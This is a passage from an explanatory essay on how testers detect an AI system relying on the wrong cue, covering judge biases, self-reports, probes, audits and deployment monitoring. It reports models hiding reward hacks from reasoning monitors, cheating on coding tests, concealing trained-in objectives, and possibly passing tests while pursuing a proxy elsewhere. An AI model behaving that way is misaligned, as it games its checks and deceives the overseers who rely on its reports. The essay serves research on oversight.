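Bharadwaj and colleagues also report two averages that correspond closely to cue validity and cue utilization. The exaggerated features correlated at −0.12 with people's preferences and at +0.36 with the reward model's. The training data had encouraged some of the reward model's preference for these features. For example, when only one of two answers contained a list, the human raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. Further training on specially built pairs reduced the overall disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5%, but disagreement on flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The reward models had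 already favored flattery less than people did, and the training pushed them further in that direction.

More recent tests sharpen the conflict by attaching the cue to the worse answer. *BabelJudge* (2026) pads an answer with repeated sentences, which makes it longer and strictly worse. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) gives wrong answers neat equations and step headings and leaves the right ones in plain text. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) instead limits differences in length when testing other features, so that a judge's preference for long answers can't be mistaken for a preference for citations.

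Judges differ in whether they favor longer or shorter answers. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges favored answers that researchers had lengthened, by 0.24 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 means no preference. Claude slightly favored the shorter ones (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). When the longer answer was complete and the shorter one had been cut off, every judge preferred the longer one in at least 88% of cases. A tester who used only pairs with a cut-off answer would have found nothing wrong with any of the judges.

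Newer models are not clearly less prone to the problem. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve such tests on judges that included GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5. For the median 2026 judge, irrelevant changes altered 9.7 more verdicts per 100 than chance alone would, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.0 for the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

These rates come from pairs that researchers built to reveal the reliance. To learn how often a judge goes wrong in ordinary use, they would have to sample ordinary comparisons, as Brunswik recommended.

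### What the tester doesn't think of

A conflict test can only compare cues that the tester has thought of. Length, lists and flattery were tested because people already suspected them. If the shopper actually goes by the stem and the tester paints only the skin, the tester will struggle to interpret the results or, worse, will misinterpret them without noticing.

The test with the yellow gem and the red line is a similar case. It set color against shape, but much of the result depended on which color grid an agent used, a cue the original test did not cover.

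Automated searches for distinguishing levels help, but they cover only the changes a designer has allowed. Testing every combination of cues is also impractical. Twenty cues make 190 pairs, and testing every pair could still miss a system that follows one cue only when two others are present.

### Cases that look like tests

A test case reveals more about which cue someone relies on when the cues disagree more strongly, but it also looks stranger. McClelland warns that unreasonably extreme cases produce arbitrary judgments and lead experts to dismiss the task as irrelevant. Anyone handed a painted banana will suspect a trick, and may then answer in a way that has little to do with how they choose bananas in a shop.

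The only danger with a simple image classifier is that it handles strange pictures badly. Geirhos and colleagues used repainted photographs partly because networks cope poorly with silhouettes and line drawings, but Kim and colleagues found low recognition rates, so repainting probably only partly solved the problem. A capable language model that can tell made-up cases from real ones could instead follow the intended goal in the test and the proxy everywhere else, and the tester would see a perfect score.

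McClelland's remedy is to keep the cases within plausible limits, or to mix a few unusual but believable cases into a representative sample. Brunswik expected such hybrid designs to become more common, despite his objections. They lose some statistical power, but the example of the ten mildly odd bananas shows that the loss can be small.

### Goals that fit all the behavior

Even with unlimited time, a tester may be unable to tell from training rewards which goal an agent has learned. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are best for both in every training situation. It considers a training method that might produce any agent that does as well as possible in those situations. If the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and one that leads to very bad results elsewhere, the method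 may produce an agent with the bad goal, because that agent earns the same reward throughout training as an agent with the intended goal.

Tests rule out some goals that training leaves open, but they cannot distinguish between goals that produce the same behavior in every training and test situation. Passing a test is evidence against the particular proxies that would have failed it.

One of the paper's examples is an agent that reports whether computer code is correct. A human engineer checks its answers, and in training the engineer is always right. The agent might learn to say whether the code is correct, or it might learn to say what the engineer would think. The answers differ only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the engineer graded a test on such code, they would mark the correct answer wrong. The paper proves that perfect feedback in training does not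 rule out the second kind of agent if the engineer would make mistakes in some situation outside training. If the engineer also makes mistakes in training, and those mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable agent will be of the second kind.

A tester could get around this by planting a subtle bug in correct code. The tester then knows the answer without spotting the flaw, and an agent that predicts what an ordinary engineer would think should call the code correct. But if the agent realizes that the tester planted the bug, it will predict that the tester expects to hear about it, and will give the honest answer for the wrong reason.

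The theorem shows what could happen but gives no probability. It assumes a method with no bias toward one capable agent over another, but real learners have biases, which might favor the intended goal or the proxy. It also covers only methods that depend on the agent's behavior, so it does not rule out learning more by examining the network itself.

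## Whether self-reports and internal measurements reveal the reliance

When behavior can't distinguish between two goals, a tester could ask the learner which cue it uses and, with an AI system, could also examine the activity inside the network. Either method might reveal a cue that nobody thought to test. But a shopper may be wrong about how she chooses bananas, and a network may represent a coin without the agent ever pursuing it.

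### What people can say about their own cues

Brunswik and Herma ran an early experiment on this in 1951, which Holzworth summarizes. They had people lift objects whose weight was associated with position, so whether an object was in the left or right hand was a cue to how heavy it was. The association was 2 to 1 for some people and 4 to 1 for others. People developed an illusion of contrast, which presumably means that an object felt too light in the hand where they had come to expect a heavy one. This perceptual learning ran counter to what they were learning consciously. If that reading is correct, a person could have correctly reported that the right hand usually got the heavier object, and so identified the cue, but been wrong about the direction of its effect on their own judgments, because they judged objects in that hand to be lighter than they were.

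In 1972, van Bolhuis-Bouma and Oostlander asked 23 students to predict the direction of an arrow that combined three other arrows with different weights. The students had 140 trials with feedback and then 80 more, in which the researchers either swapped the largest and smallest weights or stopped the feedback. Regardless of how well they did, the students could describe what they were doing only in very general terms. The researchers concluded that such judgments are automatic and hard to put into words.

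Brehmer and Qvarnström got a more encouraging result in 1973 from 60 students who diagnosed fictitious patients. The weights the students reported closely matched the correlations between the cues and their own judgments. The students could not work out the best weights for the task, but that matters less here, because a tester looking for a bad reliance wants to know the weights people actually use. Speekenbrink and Shanks also found good insight in tasks that changed.

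Studies may disagree partly because they score the reports differently. Suppose two unrelated cues correlate at 0.8 and 0.4 with a person's judgments. They account for 64% and 16% of the variation in those judgments. If the person reports that the first cue matters twice as much as the second, the report matches the ratio of the correlations but seems to underrate the first cue when scored by variation, where the ratio is four to one. The reports of Brehmer and Qvarnström's students matched the correlations and not the variation.

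But correlations are a poor guide to reliance when cues overlap. A shopper might look at and feel each banana but base her guesses only on color. In the old shop, her guesses correlate at 0.9 with color and 0.855 with softness. If her report followed those correlations, she would sincerely say that both cues matter about equally. Her report would therefore be least helpful when the cues overlap, which is also when an observer can't easily tell which one she relies on.

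### Language models that report their own weights

Language models can sometimes describe habits they learned from examples that contained no description of those habits. In *Language Models Can Articulate Their Implicit Goals*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models (trained them further) on examples of a policy, such as choosing risky options, and the models could then state the policy. They could also report policies that applied only when a particular sequence of text appeared in the prompt. This is promising for detection, since a tester might never include the text that triggers such a policy.

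Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) ran something close to a lens-model study of such reports in *Self-Interpretability*. They invented 100 characters, each with a different kind of choice to make, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each character weighed five attributes, such as ceiling height, using random weights between −100 and +100. The researchers fine-tuned two OpenAI models from 2024 on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models the weights.

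The researchers ran a regression on 5,000 new choices to find the weights the models had learned. They asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they were weighting each attribute, so that the models could not infer the weights from their choices.

| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, guessing the new weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
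| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After practice at reporting other characters' weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences it already had, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Preferences it already had, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The practice helped even with preferences that the researchers had not trained into the models. The trained models came close to the best figure for people, which Plunkett and colleagues give as about 0.80.

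However, these correlations still leave much room for error about any one cue. If the weights followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.54 would mean that the model got the direction of a preference right about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A correlation of 0.75 would raise this to 77%. Reports this accurate can help a tester choose which cues to test, but they aren't reliable enough to use alone.

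The practice also required the right answers, which Plunkett and colleagues had because they had chosen the weights themselves. A developer who suspects an unknown reliance can't train a model to report it, and has to hope that practice on known weights carries over. Plunkett and colleagues also didn't test attributes that nearly always went together in training, where people's reports are most likely to mislead.

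They also don't claim that the models look inward. Training on the choices may have taught the models to make accurate statements as a side effect. *Looking Inward* (2024) gives some evidence for a kind of privileged access, since models predicted their own behavior better than other models trained on the same data could predict it. But a model could do this by working out its response and then describing it, without knowing which cue had produced it.

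### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a tester may not have to ask which cues they used. To check whether the reasoning mentions the cues that affect the answer, researchers put a hint about the answer in a multiple-choice question. *Thought Branches* (2025) explains that such hints can change a model's answers even if the reasoning never mentions them.

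Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, tested twelve models with hints that pointed to wrong answers. The models chose the hinted wrong answer in 10,506 cases, and in 11.8% of these they mentioned the hint in neither their reasoning nor their final answer. In some of those cases, the model may have reached the same answer on its own, so the rate of unmentioned influence could be lower.

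A tester who read only the final answers would have missed more than half of the cases. The gap between reasoning and answers was very large for some models, and it also varied with the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, acknowledged the hint in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its answers. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Young found that models mentioned it in both their reasoning and their answers 58.8% of the time.

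These figures are fairly encouraging for testers who can read the reasoning, but the experiments make reliance easy to detect. The hint is a single, explicit piece of text, and the tester knows where it is. A preference for long answers, or for the right-hand side of a level, may have no such text that the reasoning could mention. *Thought Branches* proposes tracing the influence of an unmentioned hint by restarting the model many times from different points in its reasoning and seeing where the final answers begin to shift. The hint might cause one obviously bad step, or it might slightly bias many steps that each look reasonable, in which case even a careful reader could miss the reliance.

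A model may not report a cue even when the cue is in its own reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted a thought into a model's reasoning that told it to leave out an expected item, such as Einstein, and gave a reason. Some reasons were plausible and others were extreme, such as a hatred of humans. The inserted thoughts affected the models' answers, but the models generally didn't disclose this influence.

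### When training hides the evidence

A developer who sees a model describe shortcuts in its reasoning may want to train them away. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) illustrates the danger with a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

The shortcuts were reward hacks, in which a model gets a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

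Suppose the hacks also increased by 26%. Out of every 100 hacks at the start, 11 would have been unmentioned and 89 mentioned. By the end there would have been 126, with 46 unmentioned and 80 mentioned. Somebody monitoring the system by counting suspicious words would have thought the problem was more than half solved, although it had grown.

This was a small run that did not produce any released model. But Google compared it with a similar run in which the scoring had no access to the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause.

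Removing that pressure may not be enough. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that some models penalized for drifting too far from their original behavior learned to hack while their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. The penalty may have preserved the honest-sounding reasoning because it was closer to what the models wrote before training, even as their solutions changed.

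### Finding a cue inside a network

Internal measurements don't depend on what the system reports. At each layer, a network turns its input into a long list of numbers, called activations. To look for a cue, a researcher can run the network on inputs with the cue and inputs without it, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, **v**. For a new input with activations **h**, the strength of the cue is

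**v·h / ‖v‖**

which measures how far **h** extends along **v**. A tool that reads a cue from activations like this is called a linear probe.

To check whether the network uses what the probe reads, the researcher removes it:

**h′ = h − (v·h / ‖v‖²) v**

The network then continues from **h′**. For example, if **v** is (3, 4) and **h** is (2, 1), the reading is 10/5 = 2. Removing the component along **v** leaves **h′** = (0.8, −0.6), which has a reading of zero. If the network's behavior changes, something along that direction was affecting it.

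A successful probe shows that the network represents the cue, while a change in behavior is evidence that the network uses it. For example, a probe of the still-life painter's brain could find a representation of ripeness even though ripeness has no effect on which bananas the painter buys.

Overlapping cues can also fool a probe. Suppose a network encodes only color, and a researcher trains a probe for softness on bananas from the old shop. The probe could detect color instead, and its readings would correlate at 0.95 with softness. So the researcher needs bananas whose color and softness disagree, as in a cue-conflict test.

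Another risk is that the probe computes the cue itself. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used probes to predict where an agent in a box-pushing game would go and which way it would push each box. As a check, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the raw picture of the board. If this second probe had done just as well, the first probe's success would not have been evidence of a plan inside the agent.

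Detecting this reliance is much easier when the policy is simple enough to read, which the weights of a large neural network are not. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained an agent whose policy was a decision tree, a set of nested yes-or-no rules, in a small world where the goal and the lava never moved. The researchers could see from the rules, before testing the agent, that it had learned that one layout and not the general task. When they then moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck.

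### Cheese that the network sees and often ignores

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In training, the cheese had always been within a 5 × 5 region in the top right corner. They tested the agent in about 5,000 mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where it had to choose at some point between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A formula based on three distances predicted its choice 82.4% of the time. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after they controlled for path length.

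About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, each 16 × 16. In 11 of these grids, the activity tracked the cheese's position in the maze, although the agent often went to the corner instead. This makes it unlikely that the agent ignored the cheese simply because it could not recognize it in an unfamiliar place.

To find out whether the network used these grids, Mini and colleagues replaced their values with those from another maze. The agent's preferred move at the point of choice changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. This is good evidence that the grids affect behavior mainly through the information they carry about the cheese's location. The researchers could also steer the agent, within limits, by raising just one of the 32,768 activations.

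Some of their other results show why it is hard to prove that a network does not use a cue. Moving the real cheese drew the agent more reliably than editing all 11 grids did, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese. If a researcher had removed only those 11 grids and seen little change, the agent might still have been tracking the cheese in those other ways. A suppression test has the same weakness when a shopper can fall back on a second cue.

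The edits also had asymmetric effects. Mini and colleagues computed one direction for the presence of cheese and another for the corner. Subtracting the cheese direction made the agent seek cheese less, but adding it made no difference. Adding the corner direction made the agent seek the corner more, but subtracting it did not have the opposite effect. A researcher who had only added or only subtracted each direction could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

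For a tester, this study mainly helped explain the failure. Moving the cheese had already revealed it, and the researchers knew from the start to look for cheese and corners.

### Audits of models with hidden behaviors

An auditor of a language model usually has no such list. In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested how well people could audit a model without one. They trained a model to exploit the supposed preferences of reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Three of the four teams that investigated it found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

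*Diff Mining* (2026) returned to this case with an automated method that compares the scores a model gives to possible next words before and after fine-tuning. The model held 52 false beliefs, including that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. The words that stood out included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language from another of the beliefs. The method pointed to particular cues without anyone having to guess them first. However, it needs a copy of the model from before the reliance formed, and it may work less well if the reliance developed gradually over a long training run.

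Four teams and one model are too few to compare methods. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models and had an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigate each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. Extra training made the models less likely to disclose the behavior when asked. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

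| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Answering from a forced opening, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Reports from a general-purpose automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Pushing the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools did not examine the network's internals. Tools that did helped with some models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but they lowered it on the models trained most strongly against disclosure. Pushing the activations towards honesty did harm because the models often "admitted" to faults they did not have, which led the agent to follow false leads.

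One hidden behavior is a particularly clear case of reliance on a cue. The models gave only positive feedback to users who worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else, so an auditor who never claimed to work there would see nothing wrong. The agent rarely found this behavior through ordinary chat, and no internal tool helped. When it could have the model write the user's side of the conversation, it found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one such model and 14 of 16 on another. The model invented users who said they were from Anthropic, a cue the auditor had no reason to test, presumably because such users had been common in its training.

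An investigator can miss a model's reliance on a cue even when an internal measurement points to it. Some models cheated on programming problems by writing the tests' expected answers into their solutions. An internal tool flagged activity related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, which was a strong clue, but the investigating agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behavior.

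The agent's success depended heavily on how the models had acquired their behavior. Half had trained on documents that described it, and half on conversations that demonstrated it. With the best tool, the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time on the models trained on documents. On the models trained on conversations and trained most strongly against disclosure, it averaged 22.2% across all tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. A system that picks up a proxy goal from its rewards has probably never read a description of it, so the lower figures seem more relevant to goal misgeneralization. Even these may overstate how often an agent would find such a goal, since Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behavior from a short, narrow round of training may be easier to find than behavior that emerges more diffusely.

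### Signals that come before the cheating

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for warning signs during training, earlier than an audit of a finished model could find them. They trained models to solve programming problems and rewarded them for passing an incomplete set of tests. The tests had three loopholes, one of which let a program pass by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. A complete set of tests, which the models never trained on, showed whether each solution worked.

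The reward was faulty here, so this isn't goal misgeneralization. The comparison is still useful because the models also had a target (working code) and a proxy for it (passing the tests), and the researchers could observe when code passed the tests without working.

At regular points in training, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of solutions, some of which exploited a loophole. They asked the model whether each solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might pass without being correct. Two other models graded the answers. The researchers also used linear probes to look for the same three abilities in the model's activations just before it answered.

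| What the model could do | Step, from its answers | Step, from its activations |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a solution was correct | 27 | 22 |
| Predict whether the tests would accept it | 47 | 43 |
| Explain how a wrong solution could pass | 103 | 96 |

Sustained cheating, meaning cheating in at least 25% of solutions at two consecutive checks, began at about step 164. A score that combined all three abilities crossed its threshold around 40 steps earlier. The researchers chose this threshold to describe the results, so the exact lead shouldn't be taken too seriously, but they report that the score still crossed first with nearby thresholds.

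The score passed a better test by adding information that watching for cheating did not provide. Among models that cheated less than 5% of the time, those with a high score were cheating in 37% of cases 20 steps later, compared with 5% for those with a low score. Models that had been cheating 15–30% of the time but had low scores reached 25%, which was also below the 37% for the high-scoring models that had rarely cheated.

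The models' reasoning about the cheating solutions also changed. At step 40, the models treated these solutions as correct 82% of the time. By step 200, this fell to 14%, and they acknowledged that the solutions were wrong 74% of the time. The models seem to have started like the shopper who thinks yellow bananas are ripe and ended like the painter. Behavior alone could not show this change, because the cheating solutions looked the same throughout.

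The internal evidence is not fully independent of what the model says, because Beigi and colleagues built their probes from the grades that the model's own answers received. Given one high-graded and one low-graded answer, the probes ranked the pair correctly 85–90% of the time. This means they predicted what the model was about to say about a solution. If a model learned to give misleading answers, probes built from those answers could mislead as well.

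Removing the three directions from the activations is a stronger test. It lowered the cheating rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions did, while coding accuracy on a separate measure fell only from 61% to 59%. It also made ordinary test failures more common, so the directions are involved in more than cheating.

A tester can't tell from the score what a model will do. When the researchers switched a cheating model to the complete tests, its cheating rate fell from 40% to 3%, but its score stayed at about 0.73, high enough to still mark it as a cheating model. When they brought back the faulty tests, the model returned to sustained cheating in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The score seems to measure whether a model *could* exploit the tests, while the rewards determined whether it did. A behavioral test before the faulty tests returned would have suggested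 that the problem was gone, so the score gave a better warning of what would happen under the old reward.

To calculate the score, the researchers also needed a set of cheating solutions. They could identify these because they had the complete tests and had planted the loopholes themselves. The equivalent in CoinRun would be a set of levels with the coin away from its usual place. Anyone who knew to make those levels could have watched where the agent went instead of calculating a score.

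## Whether the change can be noticed while the system is in use

If testing misses a system's reliance on a cue, someone may still notice when the cue starts to fail. They can keep checking how often the system is right, but only as the right answers become available. People mostly use a judge because the target is hard to measure, so those answers tend to come late or not at all. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, monitored a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die within 14 days. It can take two weeks to find out whether such a prediction was right, and if doctors act on the prediction, the outcome may no longer show whether it was right.

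The change is also hard to notice from the judge's own behavior, because consistency (Rₛ) can stay high after a cue fails. A shopper who never hears that the bananas were unripe also has no reason to feel less confident.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) addresses the same problem with two detectors. The first detects erratic behavior by measuring how much a robot's planned actions change over time. A robot that steadily does the wrong thing would pass this check, so the second uses a separate vision-language model to assess whether the robot is making progress. The second detector is a substitute for measuring the target, and it would fail if it relied on the same bad cue as the robot.

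### Cues that stop agreeing

Brunswik thought that people cope with unreliable cues by substituting one for another, which he called vicarious functioning. A shopper who can't see a banana's color in poor light can feel how soft it is instead. This works because the cues normally agree. If color and softness stop going together, one of them may have stopped tracking ripeness. A shopper can notice the mismatch without knowing how ripe the bananas are.

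How many bananas would it take to notice? Fisher's z puts correlations on a scale where the size of chance errors depends almost entirely on the number of cases:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

If the data are normal and the old correlation is known, the number of cases needed is about

**n = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84) / (z₀ − z₁))²**

where z₀ and z₁ are the old and new values. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of catching the change. A correlation of 0.95 has a z of 1.83 and a correlation of 0.50 has a z of 0.55, so n is 7.8, or about 8 bananas.

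The last column of the table gives the number needed to detect the same change from the shopper's achievement, which requires peeling the bananas.

| Correlation between color and softness falls from 0.95 to | Bananas to look at and feel | Bananas to peel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.50 | 8 | 16 |
| 0.80 | 18 | 62 |
| 0.90 | 64 | 365 |

The smallest numbers are rough because the formula is approximate. Still, in this example, comparing the cues takes fewer cases than checking the answers, because the shopper's wavering adds noise to the answers.

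A 5% false-alarm rate is too high for frequent checks. An analyst who tested a new batch every week would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Lowering the rate to 0.1% per check would reduce that chance to about 5%. But it would then take 14 bananas to detect a fall to 0.50 and 136 to detect a fall to 0.90.

The correlation can also fall for harmless reasons. Suppose the shop stops stocking very soft and very firm bananas, which halves the spread of softness. The correlation drops from 0.95 to about 0.84, although the relationship between color and softness hasn't changed.

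Even a correct alarm doesn't show which cue has failed, because the correlation between color and softness would fall if either stopped tracking ripeness. A third cue, such as smell, might help. If smell still correlates with softness but not with color, color is more likely to have failed. But cold storage might have made both smell and softness unreliable, in which case this comparison would wrongly implicate color.

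In CoinRun, the coin had always been at the right-hand end of the level, so a program that recorded both positions could detect the change from a single level with the coin elsewhere. The records still wouldn't show whether the designers wanted the agent to reach the coin or the right-hand end.

### Whether people notice

People can use this warning only if they know which cues normally go together. The 1972 study by Knowles and colleagues in Holzworth's bibliography found that people can learn this, so a soft green banana should look odd to an experienced shopper. But the study didn't test whether people notice when the correlation changes.

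*Global Cue Inconsistency Diminishes Learning of Cue Validity* (2016) doesn't test whether people notice a change in a cue, because its "inconsistent" cue neither changed nor conflicted with another cue. In the study, 107 students opened one of three boxes and guessed which of two players had won a game. Only one box was informative, and in the inconsistent condition the player with *fewer* tokens in that box usually won. Students opened the informative box less often in this condition, but the evidence was weak (a Bayes factor of 1.22, where 1 favors neither side).

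When the useful box was right 75% or 85% of the time, students hardly increased their use of it over 400 trials, even with feedback. People who learn so little with feedback probably wouldn't notice a cue slipping from 95% to 85% without it.

In *Learning to Detect Change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2013) directly studied how people detect change. People watched a computer draw ten red or blue balls, starting from a mostly red bin. Before each draw, the computer switched permanently to a mostly blue bin with probability q. A blue draw was d times as likely from the mostly blue bin as from the mostly red one. People knew q and d, and after each ball they estimated the chance that the switch had happened.

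If the first two balls are blue, Bayes' rule gives the odds of a switch as

**(q·d² + q(1 − q)·d) / (1 − q)²**

The first term covers a switch before the first ball and the second covers a switch between the two balls. The denominator covers no switch. With q at 0.05 and d at 1.5, the chance of a switch is only 17%. With q at 0.20 and d at 9, it is 97%. (The paper prints 92%, which is the answer when q is 0.10.)

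People over-react to noisy signals in stable systems and under-react to clear signals in unstable ones, so their estimates differ too little between the two cases. Massey and Wu named this "system neglect" in 2005, after an experiment in which the system kept changing between trials, so people had little chance to get used to it.

In the 2013 experiment, 240 people therefore each completed 20 trials with one of twelve systems, and saw after each trial when the switch had happened. Their average earnings rose only from 84% to 87% of what perfect calculation would have earned, and system neglect was still present in the last four trials. People improved most when the signals were clear. They improved less in systems where a red ball often followed the first sign of a switch, and such contradictions explained 40% of the variation in learning across the twelve systems. This result is suggestive,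 but twelve systems is a small sample.

Experience reduces system neglect but doesn't eliminate it, even when people know the odds and learn the truth after every trial. Someone monitoring a deployed system usually has neither advantage. If changes are rare and the signals are noisy, they are more likely to over-react than under-react, and repeated false alarms could lead people to ignore a real one.

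### Models that rely on different cues

An analyst can compare color with softness only if they thought to record both. Another option is to train several models to rely on different features and see where their predictions differ. These differences are useful because the models can make mistakes on different inputs. *Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (2021) reports that this happened with models trained to favor different features, even when their overall accuracy was similar.

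Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, first train one model in the ordinary way. They then train a second to fit the same data while disagreeing with the first on a separate set of unlabeled examples. With two classes, the second model incurs a penalty on each unlabeled example of

**−ln(p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂)**

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to the same class. Suppose the first model goes by color and gives a soft green banana a 10% chance of being ripe. If the second model also gives it 10%, the penalty is 1.71. If the second gives it 90%, the penalty is 0.20. Training therefore pushes the second model towards softness, which fits the old bananas just as well. Each model may be confident about the soft green banana, but their average is 50%, so together they show the uncertainty that neither shows alone.

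This depends on having suitable unlabeled examples. Bananas from the old shop would be of little use, because a model that relied on softness would agree with the first model on nearly all of them. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) reports that each method of this kind works best with a particular mix of unlabeled data, and that accuracy can drop by up to 30 percentage points with other mixes.

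Armstrong and colleagues used a similar idea in their fix for CoinRun. Their agent continued learning on levels with the coin moved, without reward information, and compared two possible reward functions. It still needed one bit of outside information to determine which was right, because a correlation between cues can't identify the cue that failed. A "prudent" version without that bit pursued the average of the two reward functions.

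D3M, a method by Nguyen and colleagues, samples many variations on a model's predictions and records the largest disagreement between any variation and the model on each batch of ordinary data. Once the model is in use, D3M makes the same measurement on each new batch and raises an alarm if the disagreement is in the top 10% of the recorded values. About one ordinary batch in ten should therefore cause a false alarm.

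The table shows how often three methods detected changes that had made a model less accurate, with the false-alarm rate set at 10%. Detectron is an older disagreement method that needs the original training data and further training while the system is in use.

| Change | Cases in the batch | D3M | Detectron | Ordinary ensemble of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients at different hospitals | 10 | 38% | 24% | 13% |
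| Heart patients at different hospitals | 50 | 69% | 82% | 64% |
| Newly collected photographs | 10 | 40% | 37% | 33% |
| Newly collected photographs | 50 | 74% | 83% | 68% |
| Tissue slides from different hospitals | 10 | 89% | 97% | 14% |
| Tissue slides from different hospitals | 50 | 99% | 96% | 82% |

Detection depended heavily on the kind of change, and D3M's results were erratic. With 50 heart patients, its detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs. However, it raised few alarms over several years of hospital data in which the patients changed but the model's accuracy barely did.

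It matters whether a monitor ignores harmless changes, because it can catch nearly every failure by reacting to every change. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) describes a monitor that learns the normal ranges of many statistics, including how one variable changes given another. It missed 3% of 295 failures in the video game Seaquest, 12% of 34 in Kangaroo, and none of 46 in programs that adjust the capacity of an online service. But it responds to change whether or not the program fails, so these low miss rates don't show that its alarms are worth acting on.

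### Agents that ask for help

An agent that recognized an unfamiliar situation could stop and ask what to do. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tried this in CoinRun with the coin moved. When the agent asked, a second agent that had trained on such levels chose its next action.

At first, the agent asked for help when it was unsure which action to take. It got the coin more often than without help, but it rarely asked when it came across the coin. It mostly asked at the far right-hand wall, when it had usually already passed the coin. The researchers next used a detector for unusual observations, applied either to the screen image or to the agent's internal activations. This worked better, but no better than asking at random equally often. Asking at random clearly worked better than asking when uncertain, probably because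 more of the requests came before the agent had passed the coin.

To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs to decide when to request help. They trained both on the test levels, which would rarely be possible in practice. The program given the screen as input requested help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The program given only the agent's activations requested help 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% of the time without it, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the activations don't represent the coin at all.

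That is plausible for this agent, but it isn't a general rule. The maze agent that Mini and colleagues examined often ignored the cheese but still tracked it, perhaps because the cheese had moved around a little in training.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison, also found no dependable method. It tested 23 methods in 19 environments, with over 2,600 learned policies for when to ask for help. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random again did surprisingly well. Among policies trained with access to the test conditions, those given the raw observations did better than those given only the agent's internal information in 15 of the 19 environments. The study covers unfamiliar conditions in general, such as harder CoinRun levels, so it is only indirect evidence about misgeneralized goals.

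Early warnings can also be weak. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) tests whether a robot's planned actions change when someone rewords its instructions. This test gives some warning at the first step, but its AUROC is only 0.60. AUROC is the chance that a failing run gets a higher warning score than a successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Two other signals reached 0.70–0.79, but only from about the twelfth step, when little time was left to intervene. These figures come from one robot model and one kind of change.

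### Changes that raise no alarm

Suppose a supplier starts treating bananas with something that turns them yellow and soft without ripening them. Color and softness still correlate at 0.95, but neither tracks ripeness anymore. Measuring that correlation on more bananas would not reveal the change, and a model that relied on color would still agree with one that relied on softness. The proof that D3M works doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the correct answer for a given input stays the same. The analyst would have to peel some bananas, but about eight would usually be enough to detect a fall in achievement from 0.855 to 0.

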